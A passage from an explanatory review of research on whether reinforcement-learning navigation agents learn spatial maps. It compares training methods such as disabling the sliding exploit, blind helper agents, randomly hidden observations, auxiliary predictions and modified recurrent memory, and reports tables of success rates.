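The size of the effect depends on the network. A variant without one processing step reached 44.6% when trained and tested without sliding. Its pose estimates were only slightly worse than those of its counterpart trained with sliding (26.9% against 29.3%). Monaci and colleagues don't report a transfer test for this variant, so the evidence for the surprising result comes mainly from one design.

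### Two kinds of difficulty

Monaci and colleagues repeated the transfer with a larger network that had already learned to compare images by training on examples with known camera positions. They kept this network fixed and trained the rest of the agent by reinforcement learning. The result was the opposite of the first. All success rates below come from tests without sliding.

| How the agent learned to compare images | Trained without sliding | Trained with sliding | Trained with sliding, then without |
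|---|---|---|---|
| From the reward for navigation | 31.7% | 54.6% | 65.7% |
| Beforehand, from known camera positions | 81.7% | 59.5% | 79.6% |

Training with the sliding exploit harmed agents that could already compare images, because they learned habits that failed without sliding. Much the same happened with the PointGoal agents that Monaci and colleagues had treated as the usual case. But the exploit helped agents that still had to learn to compare images, because it brought them to places where they could learn.

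Making a task harder can remove a trivial solution, so that only a more structured strategy earns much reward. It can also remove the learning signal, the experiences of success and failure from which the agent could have learned that strategy. The conjecture about trivial solutions relies on the first effect, but the same change to a task may have both.

The earlier worked example shows how they interact. Removing the easy strategy changed the gradient from one pointing away from the map to one of +0.075 towards it. But suppose the change also makes early attempts at using a map fail almost every time, so that they earn a reward of only 0.01 instead of 0.30. The gradient is then +0.0025, which still favours the map but is 30 times weaker, and an agent with a limited training budget may learn neither strategy.

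Monaci and colleagues trained one agent, which had the larger image network, from scratch using only the navigation reward. It reached 0% of its goals with or without sliding. The same design reached 81.7% without sliding when its image network had been trained beforehand. The agent trained from scratch therefore learned nothing useful, even though its network could represent a good solution and it wasn't succeeding through a trivial one.

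This may help explain why blindness worked so well for the agents of Wijmans and colleagues. It removed information about walls and doorways but left the learning signal almost intact. At every step, the agents received their exact position and a reward that immediately reflected whether they had made progress. They also had no images to interpret, so they didn't have to learn to see before learning to navigate. When the researchers later removed the second agent's position readings too, it needed extra reward during training to learn the task.

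### Thinning out what an agent sees

*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (Lin, Yiu and Leibold, 2025) shows both effects of poorer perception in a single task. Agents with a camera had to find an invisible goal in a maze that stayed the same from episode to episode. A fixed network processed the images, and a trainable layer reduced its output to 16 numbers. In the "dense" version, the agent received these numbers unchanged. In the "sparse" version, a threshold set each number to zero about 97.5% of the time, so on average fewer than one of the 16 was nonzero at a given step.

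The researchers combined each version with different kinds of memory. One was an LSTM like the one the blind agents had. Another, modelled on the hippocampus, moved each signal one position along a chain at every step, so the agent could tell what it had seen and how long ago.

| Memory | Success with dense input | Success with sparse input |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 93% | 56% |
| Chain of positions | 71% | 86% |

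The agent with sparse input and the chain memory developed units that were active only in particular parts of the maze, somewhat like the place-sensitive neurons of animals. The agent used these units to navigate, since its average trip grew from 1,065 to 2,794 frames when Lin and colleagues scrambled the outgoing connections of the 32 units with the most information about location. Scrambling the 32 with the least did no harm. The LSTM agent with dense input had no such localized units. Its paths looked more like a visual search, probably because its images contained more information about where the goal was.

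This agrees with the conjecture so far, since the agent with poorer input had the more map-like memory and the agent with richer input succeeded without one. But the two agents also had different types of memory. When the LSTM agent received the same sparse input that went with a spatial code in the other agent, it often failed to find the goal.

The maze never changed, so the network's weights could store its layout, and the results may not carry over to unfamiliar buildings. The results also don't explain why the LSTM did badly with sparse input. It may be unable to retain such rare signals for long enough, or it may need more experience to learn to do so. Researchers could test this in the same way as with sliding, by training an LSTM agent on dense input, gradually raising the threshold, and comparing it with an agent that had sparse input from the start. If the agent that started with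 dense input did much better, the sparse input had been holding back learning, and poor perception would be a bad way to teach that network to build a map.

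## Training methods that remove the easy solution

If an easy solution keeps a sighted agent from building a map, withholding some of its visual input during training should lead it to learn a more structured strategy. Its memory should then hold more information about the layout than that of an agent that could always see. If that information is useful, the agent should also navigate better once its full vision is restored. Switching off sliding and randomizing the environment also remove easy solutions, but they change the task without restricting the agent's senses.

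### A blind helper

*Learning with a Mole* applies this idea without ever blinding the main agent. The researchers hand the memory of a sighted agent to a second, blind agent (the "mole"), which must use it to find its way around. If the memory lacks information about the walls, the helper goes wrong, and training then changes how the sighted agent writes its memory. The procedure has five steps:

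1. The sighted agent, which receives colour and depth images, travels through a building and updates a recurrent memory of 512 numbers as it goes.
2. Every 3 m, the training program copies this memory and gives it to the helper.
3. The helper sets out from that point for 20 nearby goals, one trip for each. It has the copied memory, the position of the goal, its own previous actions and a recurrent memory of its own, but no images.
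4. At each step, the program compares the helper's choice with the correct action according to the shortest path, which the simulator works out from the floor plan.
5. The error passes back through the helper into the network that wrote the memory, and training adjusts both.

The quantity that training reduces is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{j=1}^{B} L_{\text{CE}}\!\left(a_{k,j},\,a^{*}_{k,j}\right),$$

where $j$ runs over the $B$ nearby goals, $k$ over the steps of each trip, $a_{k,j}$ stands for the helper's prediction and $a^{*}_{k,j}$ for the correct action. The cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the helper gave to the correct action. If that probability is 0.9, the step adds about 0.11 to the total, and if it is 0.1, the step adds 2.3.

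In Wijmans and colleagues' memory transplant, the second agent learned to read the first agent's memory but could not influence what the first agent stored. In the method described here, the helper's errors determine what the sighted agent learns to remember.

The choice of goals matters a great deal. If nothing stands between the helper and its goal, it can follow the compass direction and ignore the memory. The researchers therefore sampled many goals 3 to 5 m away and dropped those for which

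$$\frac{d_G}{d_E}<1.5,$$

where $d_G$ is the walking distance and $d_E$ the straight-line distance. A goal 4 m away stays in the training set only if the walk to it is at least 6 m. Goals that are too far away cause a different problem, because the sighted agent may not have seen that part of the building yet, and the helper would have to guess from what houses are usually like. About 36 million short trips remained.

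So the helper can't steer by sight, and the compass alone won't get it to the goal. The researchers chose this design because they expected an agent that can see obstacles to learn to react to them rather than remember them.

The helper learns from shortest paths rather than from reward, though, so the method tests a conjecture about reinforcement learning only indirectly. After 50 million steps, the researchers discarded the helper, reset the part of the sighted agent that chooses actions, and trained the agent on PointGoal navigation for another 50 million steps with PPO, which does use reward. All the agents they compared went through this second phase, so any differences between them come from the first.

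### How much the blindness added

The researchers tested the agents in 14 unfamiliar Gibson buildings, with and without noise in the images and movements. They also tested three of the agents on a robot in an office, with 11 trips each.

| Training in the first phase | Success in simulation | Success with noise | Robot trips completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 89.6% | 74.6% | 5 of 11 |
| Imitation of shortest paths, long trips | 92.0% | 76.0% | – |
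| Imitation, long and short trips | 94.2% | 89.6% | 8 of 11 |
| Blind helper only | 92.9% | 86.8% | – |
| Blind helper and imitation | 95.5% | 90.9% | 9 of 11 |

The fairest comparison is between the third row and the last. Both agents trained on the long trips and on the same kind of short ones, but in the third row the agent made the short trips itself and could see, while in the last row a separate, blind agent made them. Using the blind agent added 1.3 percentage points in each simulated test and one successful trip on the robot.

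Even this small lead is doubtful, because the two simulation figures in the last row come from different agents. One agent, whose helper used the copied memory as its own starting memory, reached 95.5% without noise but only 80.7% with it. The other, whose helper received the copied memory at every step, reached 92.8% without noise and 90.9% with it. Neither agent beat ordinary imitation in both tests.

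The short trips made a much larger difference than the blindness did. Adding them to ordinary imitation raised success with noise from 76.0% to 89.6%. The trips were filtered so that the simplest strategy, heading straight for the goal, would usually fail. Practice on such trips may therefore matter more than whether the agent can see, which would still fit the idea that removing an easy solution helps. But the short trips also gave the agent more varied experience, and no training scheme in the comparison used unfiltered short trips, so the two explanations can't be separated.

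The agent trained with the helper alone received only 2.5 million images in the first phase, a twentieth as many as the agents in the first three rows, because the helper made most of the steps blind. It still did better than the agent trained on reward alone. The agent evidently learns a lot per image from the helper's errors, but the correct action at every step is also a far better learning signal than reward. In a scheme closer to reinforcement learning, the agent spent half its first phase on reward and half on the helper, and reached 91.5% without noise and 85.2% with it. It did much better in the noisy test than the agent trained on reward alone, but here too the helper was learning from shortest paths.

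### Less accurate floor plans with more usable routes

The researchers also trained decoders to recover a floor plan from the agents' memories after the first phase. The plan covered only what the agent had seen. They scored it by its overlap with the true plan and by its usefulness for navigation. To test usefulness, they picked ten points the agent could actually reach and checked whether the decoded plan contained a route to each.

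| Training in the first phase | Overlap with true plan | Points with a route |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 31.0% | 37.9% |
| Imitation, memory reset for each trip | 25.5% | 45.2% |
| Imitation, memory carried over | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Blind helper and imitation | 19.8% | 66.5% |

The agent trained on reward alone had the most accurate floor plans. This fits the conjecture poorly, since the agent could always see and nothing forced it to remember. However, the comparison doesn't include an untrained network. In the 2023 experiment on a sighted agent, an untrained network's memory gave an overlap of 42.9%, so 31.0% may not mean that the agent trained on reward alone had learned to store the layout.

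Overlap counts every cell of the plan equally, but some cells matter more. A decoded plan that closes off a doorway can be almost entirely right and still show no route to half the house. The helper's errors depend on openings and obstacles along the way, so it makes sense that they would produce a memory with better routes and less accurate walls. The advantage also held under noise, where the decoded plans had routes to 64.8% of the points, compared with 18.4% for the agent trained on reward alone.

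The second test favours plans with too much free space, because a decoded plan that left out every wall would contain a route to every point. When the researchers also compared route lengths with the true lengths, the lead was narrower, at 14.7 against 10.1. In the conference version, they call this part of the work "speculative".

The third row of the table is the imitation agent that reached 94.2% and 89.6% in the navigation tests. It had by far the worst floor plans, yet it navigated about as well by the end of training as the agents that had learned with the helper. Its training may have harmed its memory, because after each short trip the program moved it back to the main route without resetting its memory, as if it had walked there. The second phase of training may also have repaired some of the damage. Still, if withholding sight produced a more useful memory, it helped the agents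 very little in these buildings, as expected if the rival explanation is right.

### Hiding observations at random

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, withheld input from the agent itself, and trained it on reward alone. At each step, their agents saw the real observation $o$ with probability $p$. The rest of the time they received a substitute from a second network, $M$:

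$$\tilde o_{t+1}=\begin{cases}o_{t+1} & \text{with probability } p,\\ M(\tilde o_t,\,a_t) & \text{with probability } 1-p.\end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde o_t$ is the observation the agent received at the previous step, real or not, and $a_t$ is the action it took. The agent couldn't tell whether an observation was real. Training adjusted both networks to increase the reward and never compared the substitutes with the real observations. $M$ could therefore produce anything that helped the agent, but a good prediction should help a lot when real observations are rare.

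One task was to swing up a pole that hangs from a cart and balance it by moving the cart. Agents still managed this when they saw only 10% of the observations, and at 5% they succeeded about half the time. To test whether $M$ had learned how the pole moves, Freeman and colleagues trained new agents entirely in the environment $M$ simulated, then gave them the real task. The new agents did best when $M$ came from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of the observations. When the original agents had seen much more, $M$ never learned the pole's motion, because it was "not needed to solve the task".

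$M$ also learned selectively. It captured the essentials of swinging the pole up, which is hard. It got balancing slightly wrong, so its simulated pole came to rest at an angle, but balancing an upright pole is easy for an agent that occasionally sees it. New agents learned less well inside an explicitly trained prediction network of the same size than inside $M$, though a prediction network ten times wider was no worse.

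The second task shows where the method fails. Agents on a grid collected apples and avoided fires, and could see only the 5 by 5 squares around them. To predict the next view, a network only has to shift the current one by a square, in the direction opposite to the agent's movement. Freeman and colleagues tried two designs for $M$:

- A convolutional network, which applies the same rule at every square, learned accurate shifts most often when agents saw about half the observations. But a typical one learned them only for moves down and to the right, which was enough for the agent to do well.
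- A fully connected network, with nearly nine times as many weights, learned nothing that the researchers could interpret as a shift. Its agents did almost as well as the others.

Withholding input forced these agents to compensate for the gaps somehow, but it didn't force them to learn the structure an observer would expect. An agent that manages by moving in only two directions has arguably found a new easy solution.

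In the third task, a car-racing game, agents could still drive when they saw 30% of the frames. Freeman and colleagues then froze $M$ and trained a very simple policy to drive using only the ten numbers inside it. On average, this policy drove best when $M$ came from agents that had seen about 40% of the frames. Agents that see too much don't need to predict, but with far fewer frames, the original agents saw too little of the track to have much chance of learning to. The best rate varied between tasks, from about 3% to about 50%.

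These results are the best evidence that withholding input can make an internal model emerge from reward alone. But they don't show that seeing everything prevents agents from learning something useful, because a predictive model may not help an agent that already sees everything. The conjecture depends mainly on whether agents trained with gaps in their input do better than agents trained without them once the gaps are removed. The reported scores don't test this, because they are for agents that still had the gaps.

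*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how withholding input affects learning. The agents had several cameras or other sensors, and at each training step the researchers hid a random number of these, always leaving at least one. On six driving and robot tasks, the agents learned more slowly at first but finished with similar or slightly higher scores, and their results varied less. These agents were trained explicitly to predict their observations, so the experiment can't show whether a predictive model would emerge without such training. Both this paper and *MEMBOT* (2025) study robustness to faulty sensors. In *MEMBOT*, a robot kept 65% to 80% of its performance when half its observations were missing.

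### Masking and starting small

Masked image pre-training, in which a network first learns to fill in missing parts of pictures, relies on the same reasoning. Researchers often hide most of the picture, because a network can fill a small gap by continuing the colours around it, without learning anything about the objects. In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman made a related argument that limitations can help learning, an idea he called "starting small". His recurrent networks failed to learn an artificial language with nested clauses when they received complex sentences from the start. They succeeded if they began with simple sentences, or if he restricted their memory at first and gradually extended it. But in 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that similar networks learned such languages at least as well without starting small. Elman's second method also restricted memory,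 which a map-building agent needs.

A recent experiment bears more directly on the conjecture's second premise, that trivial solutions keep structured strategies from emerging. *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) studied models that could learn the rules of a small world by reading a description of them or by inferring them from a grid. Models that always had the description did badly on instances the paper calls "unsupported", and some collapsed when the description was hidden. The researchers then trained new models with the description hidden in a random half of the training samples. In every setting tested, these models did better on the unsupported instances than models that had never received a description, though they lost 1 or 2 points on another test. With the description hidden, they did about as well as models that had never had one.

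In this case, constant access to an easy source of information seems to have kept the models from learning a skill that would have helped them. However, the results come from single splits of the data, and the models learned from a fixed set of samples rather than by trial and error.

### Extra predictions with sight intact

Designers can also give the agent another reason to remember without changing what it can see. In *Teaching Agents how to Map* (Marza, Matignon and colleagues, 2021), the agent had to find three coloured cylinders in an unfamiliar building in a given order. It might pass the third while looking for the first, and remembering that cylinder's location would save time later.

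The agent trained with PPO, but at each step it also had to make up to three predictions from its recurrent memory. It had to say whether it had already seen its current target during the episode and, if so, in which direction and how far away the target was. The training program added the errors to the usual PPO loss:

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+0.25\,(L_{\text{direction}}+L_{\text{distance}}+L_{\text{seen}}).$$

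After training, the agent no longer used these predictions to choose its actions.

A plain recurrent agent found all three cylinders in 16.7% of test episodes when trained without the extra predictions and in 43.0% when trained with them. Marza and colleagues also tested an agent that received a correct map of the objects it had seen so far, which succeeded in 32.8% of episodes. A bug sometimes gave this agent too much information, but the effect was small. Remembering the objects therefore earned considerably more reward, and the plain recurrent network could do it, but agents of the same design mostly failed to when trained for the same 70 million steps on reward alone.

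This is one of the clearest cases of a sighted agent failing to learn a useful spatial skill, and a lack of need can't explain it. An easier strategy, such as searching the building afresh for each cylinder, may have kept the agent from learning to remember. But the agent did learn to remember when it had to make the extra predictions, even though the easier strategy was still available. Designers evidently don't have to remove the easy solution if they can strengthen the learning signal for the harder one. A defender of the conjecture could answer that the predictions themselves have no easy solution, since an agent can't point to a cylinder behind it by looking ahead.

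It also matters what the agent has to predict. In a version with a built-in map, success on the validation buildings rose as follows:

| Extra predictions | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 21.8% |
| Whether the target has been seen | 22.4% |
| Distance | 27.3% |
| Direction | 40.2% |
| All three | 49.2% |

Direction helped most, perhaps because the agent can act on it immediately. Linear decoders also recovered all three facts better from agents trained this way, as expected. But a direction and a distance contain much less information than a floor plan. An agent could store them as a separate vector for each cylinder, like the simulated insect that finds its way between feeding sites without a map.

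Training an agent to predict the whole floor plan doesn't necessarily work better. *Learning with a Mole* combined this with ordinary imitation on long trips. The success rate rose from 92.0% to 94.9% without noise, but only from 76.0% to 76.7% with it. The paper suggests that an agent that learns more geometric detail than it needs may cope less well when conditions change.

Training agents on extra tasks goes back at least to *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), in which agents in mazes also had to predict depth and recognize when they had returned to a place. The agents learned much faster and performed much better. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that agents with better spatial representations also used spatial strategies more. It tentatively suggests that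 some extra tasks help more than others because they are easier for the agent to learn. If so, a good extra task is almost the opposite of a hard problem with the easy solution removed.

All these methods need information from the simulator. Marza and colleagues, for example, had to give the training program the true positions of the agent and the cylinders. This is no obstacle in simulation, but if an agent learns a map from this information, the map hasn't emerged from reward.

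### A memory suited to space

The agent's network may make maps hard to learn. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simple exercise in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*. A simulated robot moved about at random and received each landmark's position relative to itself, along with a label of 0 or 1. At the end, the network had to recall the labels and work out where each landmark now lay relative to the robot. LSTMs and three other common designs learned the labels perfectly but estimated the positions poorly.

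The second job is harder because the remembered positions change whenever the robot moves. If it turns by an angle $\theta$, a landmark at $(x, y)$ gets a new first coordinate of the form $x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta$, in which a remembered number multiplies one that depends on the movement. When an LSTM computes new content for its memory, it adds the input and the old memory together. Yang and colleagues inserted a multiplication:

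$$g_t=\tanh\!\big(s_t\odot(W_x x_t+W_h h_{t-1}+b)\big),\qquad s_t=W_s x_t+b_s .$$

Here $x_t$ is the current input, $h_{t-1}$ is the network's previous output, $g_t$ is the new content, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. Except for $s_t$, this is the usual LSTM formula. The network with this change learned to keep track of the landmarks, though more slowly than it learned their labels.

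The researchers then gave the new memory to a robot with a forward-facing depth camera and trained it with PPO to reach distant goals. The memory alone raised the success rate from 61.8% to 65.7%. When they also used deep mutual learning, which trains two agents side by side and penalizes each for choosing differently from the other, the memory raised it from 63.5% to 78.9%. Deep mutual learning is meant to keep agents from settling on a poor strategy too early. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents otherwise rely on what is easy to learn, such as the order of events, and neglect spatial memory because it develops more slowly.

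Their explanation is very close to the conjecture's second premise. It would mean that even a network well suited to spatial memory may not learn to use it while something easier works, and that a change in the training method can help without any loss of sight. But the gain was uneven across the four kinds of terrain:

| Terrain | LSTM | New memory |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 70.3% | 76.0% |
| Pillars | 78.2% | 81.0% |
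| Stairs | 33.1% | 82.8% |
| Pits | 72.7% | 75.6% |

Stairs account for about four-fifths of the overall improvement. In mazes, where a map would presumably help most, success rose by less than 6 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the result on stairs to the many surfaces hidden from view there, but climbing also takes skills that have little to do with remembering a layout. They acknowledge that they don't know what information the memory holds, and they didn't use decoders to look for a map in the trained robots.
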